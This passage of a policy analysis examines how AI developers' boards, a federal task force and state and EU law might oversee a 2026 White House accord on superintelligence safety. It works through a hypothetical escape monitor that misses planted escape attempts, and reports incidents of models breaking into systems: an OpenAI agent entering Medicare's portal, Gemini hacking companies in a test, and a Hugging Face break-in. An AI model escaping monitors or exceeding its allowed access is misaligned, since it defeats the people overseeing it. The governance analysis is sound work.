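The last test is weak for companies this large. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Even if that were a whole year's revenue, the chief executive of a customer that paid Anthropic $840 million would still pass. The board could still decide that the relationship was too close, but it wouldn't have to.

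Independent directors may also own shares, because the exchanges wrote these rules to protect shareholders from executives. A director with $20 million in shares has a good reason to stop a chief executive from wasting the company's money, but also has a reason to let it release a profitable model on time.

None of the independence tests concerns AI. A retired banker who has never seen a model's transcript can pass them, but a safety researcher who left the company two years ago fails. Lawyers at Alston & Bird write in Law360's *How Boards Can Shrink The AI Governance Gap* that most companies lack directors who understand AI well enough to oversee it. The article is about companies in general. Directors of AI developers have had more reason to learn about AI, but passing the independence tests doesn't show that they have.

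### The audit committee as a model

Every listed company already has an audit committee, which oversees its accounts. Congress strengthened these committees in 2002 after the Enron scandal, and the rules governing them cover much that the accord leaves open.

| | Audit committee of a listed company | The accord's committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Usually at least three, who can take no consulting fees from the company | "Independent", with no definition or minimum number |
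| Knowledge | All can read financial statements; at least one has a financial background | No requirement |
| Outside auditor | The committee hires, pays and can dismiss it | The committee receives its reports |
| Complaints from staff | The committee must have a confidential, anonymous channel for accounting concerns | Not mentioned |
| Advisers | The committee can hire its own at the company's expense | Not mentioned |
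| Publication | The company publishes the auditor's opinion every year | Not mentioned |

The audit committee also has an easier job, because accountants have detailed standards for deciding whether accounts are right. Even so, a committee with expert members can miss serious problems. An accounting professor chaired Enron's audit committee, and the company still hid enormous debts.

### What the committee may do

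Under the fourth layer, the committee oversees and hears from "internal and external auditors and evaluators" as well as the teams that run the controls. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reports the layer's wording nearly in full. The internal auditors are presumably the second layer's team. If so, that team should report to the directors, and a company that left it under a product executive would be ignoring the fourth layer as well as weakening the second.

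The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not say that the committee may hire the auditor, stop a release or publish anything, so a company could argue that its committee has none of these powers. But the committee can hardly "oversee" an auditor whom the chief executive can dismiss. It must also ensure that problems get fixed. If engineers can't repair a monitor before a launch, directors without the power to postpone the launch can only ask for a repair afterwards.

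The board can settle all this in the committee's charter, which sets out the committee's powers. Doing so would take one vote and would not require changing the accord.

A company could use its existing audit committee or set up a new one. The audit committee already has independent members, a regular timetable and experience of dealing with auditors. It also has a full agenda, so safety could easily be left until the end of a long meeting about the accounts. A new committee would have more time, but boards are small and may struggle to staff it. Nvidia could reasonably use its audit committee because it mainly sells chips, but a company that trains frontier models all year needs a separate one.

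At least one committee member should have enough technical expertise to read a technical report and notice if the auditor tested only the easy cases. Other members can bring different skills. A former regulator, for example, may be better than a computer scientist at spotting evasive answers. The committee should also have money for its own technical adviser, so that it doesn't have to rely on management to judge management's own explanations.

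**Meetings without executives.** The New York Stock Exchange requires audit committees to meet separately with management, the internal auditors and the outside auditor. The AI committee should do the same at every regular meeting. If private sessions happened only when something was wrong, an auditor would imply an accusation just by asking for one.

**Frequency.** A committee that meets every three months will take about six and a half weeks, on average, to hear of a new fault. A company could easily launch a model in that time. Quarterly meetings are enough for routine reports, as long as the head of the internal team or the auditor can call an emergency meeting within two days.

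The committee's power to delay a model is the most contentious choice. Executives can fairly object that part-time directors understand the model less well than they do, and that a month's delay may be very expensive. Directors who approved every launch would also have the same conflict as an internal team with a full veto. But the committee can leave routine launches to management and step in only when the internal team or the auditor reports a serious, unrepaired fault. It would then need to understand only that fault and what could happen if the company launched anyway, which is reasonable to ask of a director.

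### The six boards

All six companies already have something to build on, but only OpenAI and Anthropic have committees that clearly focus on AI safety. The entries for Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia describe their position in 2025.

| Company | Closest existing committee | Who controls the board |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors |
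| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee | A trust elects most directors; the founders have the next biggest say |
| Google | Alphabet's risk and compliance committee, which it agreed to create in 2025 | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes |
| Meta | Privacy committee; audit and risk committee | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes |
| Nvidia | Audit committee | Shareholders in general; Jensen Huang has under 4% |
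| xAI | Unclear | Elon Musk, through SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 |

**OpenAI's** committee has the strongest formal powers. When the company set it up in May 2024, Sam Altman was a member. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI confirmed this power in October 2025 in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing its change of corporate structure.

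Under those agreements, the committee belongs to the foundation's board, not the company's. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings but isn't one of its directors. On a very literal reading of the Accord, OpenAI's committee may not belong to the right board, though its distance from the company probably makes it more independent. More seriously, the committee already had these powers when executives dismissed two employees' emails about poor monitoring. Either the committee didn't receive the warning, or it did too little about it.

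Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the company's share prospectus of 26 October. Vas Narasimhan is chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell is a former White House official under Trump. Neither is an AI researcher. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, as Anthropic pointed out when he joined the board. That experience is useful because drug companies must show regulators that a product is safe before they sell it. But he also runs a very large company, and if he is away during an emergency, Liddell will be the only committee member present.

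Meta may have the most useful precedent. Its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission over users' privacy required an independent privacy committee of the board and an outside assessor who reports directly to it every quarter. Meta could copy this arrangement for AI almost unchanged. Alphabet's new risk and compliance committee came out of a shareholder lawsuit over alleged competition violations, so its directors may know more about antitrust law than about the risk of AI models escaping human control.

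### When a founder controls the votes

The stock exchanges' independence rules mainly test a director's ties to the company. At Meta, a director also needs to be independent of Zuckerberg, whose votes alone can decide any ordinary board election. Zuckerberg might vote a committee member off the board the year after that member delayed one of his most important models. Replacing a safety director just after a dispute would look terrible, which gives the member some protection, but only if the public finds out about the dispute.

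Friendship and gratitude can also compromise a director's independence. In 2024 a Delaware judge found that several Tesla directors who had approved Musk's pay package were too close to him to negotiate it properly. The state's Supreme Court later restored the package, ruling that cancelling it was the wrong remedy. Musk also controls SpaceX, which should therefore explain publicly why each member of its committee is independent of him as well as of the company.

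Anthropic tries to solve this problem with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the prospectus creates five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy. A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). But Anthropic states that the trust elects most of the directors, and that its trustees hold no shares and receive no part of the profits. Narasimhan and Liddell hold seats that the trust fills, so the founders can't simply vote them out.

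The trust's majority can be fragile, though. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by LessWrong member loops (2026), lists the directors as of early October. The trust had four of the seven seats, but one of its four was vacant. The other three seats belonged to Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and an investors' representative. The chief executive breaks ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided if the trust's three directors had wanted to hold back a model and the other three had wanted to release it.

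Outsiders also disagree about how much power the trust has. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees vote with them. The trust agreement wasn't public when loops wrote, so outsiders couldn't check how shareholders might dissolve the trust. An earlier LessWrong post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warns that real power in an AI company may not match the documents, citing OpenAI as the example. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him soon left the board.

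Even if the trust is as strong as Anthropic intends, it may not focus on safety. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic on the trust's design, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a group of experts in AI and ethics. Mowshowitz thinks it now looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

The trust is meant to keep the board independent, but it has also made it easier for an executive to help choose directors. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which doesn't need an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

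### Directors' duty to monitor

In Delaware, shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf if the directors made no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or if they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. These are called Caremark claims, after a healthcare company whose case a court decided in 1996. Shareholders have to prove bad faith, not just carelessness. The judge in the original case called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

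Some later cases have gone better for shareholders. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. The company's board had no committee for food safety and no regular way of hearing about it, and in 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a lawsuit against the directors go ahead. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a similar case against Boeing's directors, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee for aircraft safety either, and the case settled for $237.5 million.

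If dangerous models are the main risk of an AI developer's business, its board probably needs a regular way to hear about them. The accord's committee would provide one, which would protect the directors as well as the public.

Judges have been more lenient about computer security. In 2022 one dismissed a case against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had used to reach its customers, even though the full board had reportedly not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. The judge thought this was poor oversight but not bad faith, and noted that the directors had not let the company break the law. That matters here because the accord is voluntary, so a company can break it without breaking the law. *Operational AI Washing*, written by lawyers at Akerman and published in Law360, notes that no final Delaware decision has yet applied Caremark to a failure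 of AI governance.

The duty also depends on where a company is incorporated. Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI were Delaware companies in 2025, but SpaceX had moved to Texas the year before. Texas now lets large companies require shareholders to own as much as 3% of the shares before bringing this kind of lawsuit. At a company worth more than $1 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth more than $30 billion.

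Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance investors' interests against a wider public good. That duty should make an expensive delay easier to defend in court, but it doesn't require the directors to delay anything. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) finds that the prospectus leaves the company "wiggle room".

Written reports increase the legal risk that the duty creates for directors who do nothing. Shareholders with a proper reason can inspect a board's minutes and some of its papers before they sue. If an auditor writes in March that a monitor doesn't work, and a model escapes past it in June, the shareholders' lawyers will ask for that report first.

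Some company lawyers will therefore be tempted to suggest vague reports or a briefing by telephone. This would be bad for safety and would give the directors little protection, because a board without proper records may look as if it had no system. Directors are better protected by a record of what they decided, their reasons and the date by which they wanted a repair. A director who reads about a failure and makes a reasonable decision that turns out to be wrong is unlikely to be held liable under Caremark.

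### An illustration: a broken monitor goes to the committee

The escape monitor in the earlier hypothetical example scored above its 90% standard overall but missed 16 of the 20 planted escape attempts that used one method. In this version of the example, the committee can suspend tests and the auditor is still under contract.

| Day | What happens | How it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The internal team repeats the test and confirms the fault | The head of monitoring disputes the result for weeks |
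| 1 | The team reports to the committee's chair and to management at the same time | An executive asks to see a draft first and softens it |
| 3 | The committee meets and questions the team without executives present | The chair leaves the matter for the next quarterly meeting |
| 3 | It suspends tests that rely on the monitor and gives engineers 14 days | It "notes" the report and decides nothing |
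| 17 | The engineers say that they have repaired the monitor | The company closes the case |
| 21 | The team plants 60 new attempts using the same method, and the monitor catches 48 | The team reuses the old attempts, which the monitor now recognises |
| 35 | After a second repair, the monitor catches all 60 in another new set | The engineers have moved to the next launch |
| 42 | The auditor repeats the test with its own attempts, and the committee closes the case | Nobody has asked the auditor to come back |

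The easiest mistake is to close the case on day 17, when the engineers believe they have fixed the monitor, everyone wants to resume testing, and the directors have been told in writing that the monitor is repaired. But the monitor now catches only 80% of these attempts, which is far better than before and well short of the standard.

Even the perfect score on day 35 leaves some doubt, since a monitor that missed one attempt in 20 would still catch 60 in a row about 5% of the time. The committee has to decide whether the result is good enough for the model in question. It might accept it for a weak model but ask for several hundred more attempts before anyone tests a strong one.

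The suspension lasts 39 days, and management will probably ask to end it sooner. The committee could let some tests resume on a network with no physical connection to the internet, with a staff member watching each run. If the committee had no power to suspend tests, all of them would continue during the repairs.

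## Who follows up, and what happens if a company falls short

The accord names nobody outside the company who can step in if a board committee ignores a broken monitor, and it sets no penalty. Five days after the signing, Trump created a body that could at least ask questions.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. He used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, so he knows how audits work. The three vice chairs are:

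- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers
- Scott Kupor, who runs the office that manages the federal workforce
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief

The vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks are also on the task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps banks, power companies and others defend their networks, is not on it. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts say the group could have trouble working with such companies without the agency.

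The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. From then it has 120 days, until around 12 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the study's three subjects, of which "model control and accountability" is closest to the accord.

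Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord itself. The working group is the closest thing the accord has to a supervisor. The last December deadline falls 12 days before the 120 days end, so the task force could say in its report which companies met the deadlines, though it has not promised to.

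The task force can call companies in, ask for evidence and embarrass a company that refuses. No published account of its charter describes a power to fine anyone, search a company's records or block a model. It also has a reason to hold back, because part of its job is to prevent excessive regulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

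Some of its leaders have considerable power in their own agencies, though. Ferguson's agency can sue a company for deceiving customers, and Michael's buys AI for the armed forces.

### Reporting incidents to the government

The task force's first public act was a warning on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. Its leaders told all AI companies, not just the six signatories, to disclose incidents immediately and repair the damage. They said they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and that reporting was "not optional". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

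The warning asked for more than the companies had agreed to. It cited a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers, presumably the accord, but under the accord's four layers, reports go to a company's own directors. A task force can't create a legal duty by issuing a statement. Congress would have to pass a law, or an agency would have to use a power it already has. Curi and colleagues found nothing in the statement about penalties or enforcement. A company that wants the government's goodwill will probably comply anyway, at least when an incident is serious enough to become public.

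Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). On 12 November he told the task force about progress on national reporting standards, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The task force had not adopted a rule by then, EconoTimes reports in *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

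A useful standard would have to specify whom to tell and how soon. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two cases where there was no such standard. After an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, the company waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

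Two reports would work better than one. A company could send a short notice to a staffed address within a day or two of finding an incident, then a full account some weeks later. The standard also needs to require a minimum amount of searching for incidents, or a company could avoid the deadline by never looking.

Companies are also more willing to report if doing so won't get them sued. A White House memo dated 7 December gives federal agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats and to propose ways to reduce the legal risk. Companies would still have to fix the flaws they report, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026).

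Who gets this protection matters because a hospital that reports an attack by somebody else's model is a victim, while the model's developer may be at fault. According to The Express Tribune, the November discussion was about operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes the task force as encouraging regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. The Express Tribune's account fits the administration's own statement better.

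There is still a case for giving developers limited protection. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes can usually avoid a penalty, so safety researchers get reports they would not otherwise see. The protection excludes crimes and accidents. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that quickly reports a near miss, but not one that hides a break-in for three months.

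### Federal routes to enforcement

**Deceptive statements.** The FTC can act against a company that misleads customers about something that matters to them. It would have a good case against a developer that told customers in January that an independent auditor was checking its controls when it hadn't hired one. If the developer admitted that it was still looking for an auditor, it would have broken its word to the president but wouldn't have deceived customers.

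The FTC has enforced voluntary promises this way before. American companies could join programmes for protecting Europeans' personal data by publicly promising to follow certain rules, and the FTC acted against dozens that falsely claimed to take part. Lawyers can argue that the accord works the same way once a company advertises that it complies, but no court has decided that it does. A company could also dispute what words like "should" and "partner with" require.

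The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It normally gets an order telling the company to stop, and can seek large penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook, now Meta, accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated the order.

The FTC is already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in October that the agency had demanded documents from both companies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The inquiry began in the summer, before the accord. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives too, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). These demands for information don't establish that either company broke the law.

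Ferguson's two jobs can conflict. As a vice chair of the task force, he wants companies to be frank about their failures, but as chairman of the FTC, he may sue them over what they admit. He may also hesitate to bring a case that makes the president's accord look like a failure. The task force could reduce the problem by publishing a rule on when it passes incident reports to FTC investigators.

The administration has generally sought to restrain the FTC on AI. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a review of investigations begun under President Biden and for changes to past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". In line with the plan, the FTC set aside an order in December 2025 against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. But the current investigation began under Ferguson, so he is evidently willing to look into AI companies.

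**Statements to investors.** Investors can sue over a false statement about something important if the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The rule for a prospectus is stricter, because buyers of the shares generally don't have to prove the company meant to mislead them. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to describe its controls accurately in its prospectus.

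The SolarWinds case, which also led to the lawsuit against the company's directors, is a useful guide. In 2024 a federal judge let the SEC pursue fraud claims over a detailed description of security practices on the company's website, but dismissed claims over vaguer statements in press releases and blog posts. The SEC dropped the case in 2025, before a verdict.

Under the ruling, a company can be sued for falsely promising to review every alarm within 24 hours, but almost certainly not for saying "We take safety seriously." Company lawyers will therefore prefer the vaguer statement, even though it is useless to an auditor.

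**Government contracts.** In May the Pentagon made agreements with companies including SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, according to NTD's *Pentagon Forges Partnership With Leading AI Companies* (2026). An agency could make an outside audit a condition of such a contract. A company that lied about the audit to get paid could then owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. There is no sign that any agency has written the accord's layers into a contract.

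The government cut ties with Anthropic earlier in the year, so it is willing to use its buying power against an AI developer. But that dispute was about Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used in autonomous weapons, not about weak controls. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) says a federal judge ruled the Pentagon's blacklisting unlawful in August. If so, an agency would be safer legally enforcing a clear contract condition than imposing a punishment it devised afterwards.

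Criminal law offers less. The main federal law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally got into a computer without permission, and Fischer and Presta argue that such a person is hard to identify when a model acts by itself.

The remaining penalty is damage to **reputation**, which Trump's phrase "morally binding" implies. A company that can't name its auditor in January may face difficult questions in interviews and from business customers. This penalty has little effect on faults that nobody outside the company hears about.

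### State and European duties

Some signatories already have binding duties under state and EU law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) take effect at the start of 2027. The EU AI Act has rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with them.

| Rule | Controls | Internal team | External auditor | Board committee |
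|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes: publish a safety framework and follow it | No, but the framework must describe internal governance | No, but the developer must describe its use of outside assessors | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes: publish a safety framework | No known requirement | No known requirement | No known requirement |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes: publish a safety framework | No known requirement | Yes, every year from 2028 | No known requirement |
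| EU AI Act | Yes: test models, reduce serious risks and secure the models | No | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes, in more detail | Yes: internal audit or an equivalent | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, or another independent body |

The EU code is the only one that covers all four layers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, and xAI signed the safety chapter. These four companies had already made promises quite close to the accord's, under a regulator's oversight. Meta refused to sign the code, so the accord may change more at Meta.

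SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a smaller model could be dangerous and not be covered. For the companies it covers, SB 53 might make parts of the accord enforceable. A developer must comply with its own published framework, so if that framework promised a yearly test of its controls by an independent auditor, California's attorney general could sue if the test didn't happen. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but no court has tested whether either rule can be used to enforce the accord.

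The state laws' weakest point is incident reporting. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours but use essentially the same definition, which mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Fischer and Presta conclude that no model's escape so far has clearly met that definition. A developer could therefore comply with all three laws without reporting a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

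Europe's definition of a serious incident has a similar problem. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident at all, because it caused no deaths, serious damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission says serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The investigation may settle the question.

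SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue, which would be $3 billion for a company that takes in $100 billion.

### How companies kept their 2023 promises

The best evidence on whether AI companies keep voluntary promises comes from the commitments they made to the Biden White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023 and nine more over the next year. They included all six of the accord's signatories except xAI.

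In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had done what it promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on securing their models' weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

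These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security might say little about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. A company could also score well by describing a practice it follows badly. The study can't show whether the promises changed anything, because some companies would have tested their models without them.

Only some of the 2023 promises resemble the accord's. The companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders test models before release and to make it easier for other people to report flaws, but they did not promise to have an outsider audit their controls or a board committee supervise the work. The 83% is therefore not the chance that OpenAI keeps its side of the accord.

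The study shows how much companies vary when nobody requires them to report their progress. It also suggests that signatories could easily improve the accord by each publishing a page every January stating what they had done on each layer, with evidence. Outsiders could then score the accord in the same way.

### For and against a voluntary accord

Supporters can argue that a voluntary agreement works faster than a law. The companies agreed to hire auditors 93 days after signing, while Illinois won't require an audit until 2028. A voluntary agreement is also easier to change, which helps because a test can go out of date within months. Trump worries that regulation would help China catch up.

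The speed is real, but so far only in hiring auditors, not in finishing audits. Flexibility is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a law, but a much weaker reason to have no law, because Congress could require an independent audit and let an agency update the technical standards, as it did for company accounts. The worry about China has some merit as an objection to rules that would stop training for months, but not to checking whether a test network has a route to the internet, which hardly slows anyone down.

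Critics, including Tom Wheeler, mainly object that the companies set their own standards and suffer no penalty for missing them. There is good evidence that this can go badly. American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of the programme reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies did. At the time the programme had no real penalties and, unlike the accord, no outside audits.

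Private agreements can also favour the companies that write them. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump about the confidential framework for giving the government early access to models. They warned that sharing rules only with the largest companies could shut out smaller laboratories and let the industry capture its regulator. The groups ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. The complaint applies less directly to the accord because its text is public, but the standards due in January will be internal to each company.

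Supporters have a better example in nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American plant operators founded an institute that inspects and grades its members' plants. Operators took the grades seriously, partly because insurers used them and partly because another accident anywhere could have ruined the whole industry. AI developers may come to see an accident at one company as a similar threat to them all. But the nuclear institute always had the backing of a federal regulator that could shut a plant down.

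Commercial pressure is the best argument for a binding rule. Anthropic loosened its policy in February on the grounds that one careful company can't hold back alone. The same reasoning applies to an expensive audit or a launch that a board committee postpones. A law would impose those burdens on every competitor, including developers that never signed the accord. The accord is worth having until such a law exists, and the companies' experience with it could improve the law.

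### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. They were already planning a "flood of AI bills" in November, according to a headline in The Express Tribune. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the news site Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Trump would still have to sign it, or two thirds of each house would have to override his veto. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate.

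The companies wrote that turning the accord's measures into law might eventually make sense. That makes it harder for them to oppose a law that copies the accord, though they can still say it's too soon.

Incident reporting probably has the best chance of becoming law. The administration has already called it an obligation, and the task force's standards could supply the details. Audits have the next best chance, since Congress could borrow from Illinois, and the 2002 rules for audit committees offer a model for the boards. The controls will be hardest to write into law, partly because Congress would have to define "unintended" access.

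Some proposals go further than the four layers. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make developers tell the government how they use AI to build new models. The public now relies on voluntary arrangements, such as METR's at Anthropic, for that information.

Congress often struggles to pass even technology laws that businesses want. A 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, and industry considers it essential. Congress has let those protections lapse before, and in September it extended them only until 11 December.

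The hardest bargaining will probably be over state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court, and many developers would prefer one federal rule to several state ones. A federal law might therefore pass only if it also overrides state laws. If Congress simply copied the accord's page into law and cancelled the state rules, developers would have to have a board committee, but they might no longer have to publish a safety framework, as California requires, or meet the deadlines all three states set for reporting incidents.
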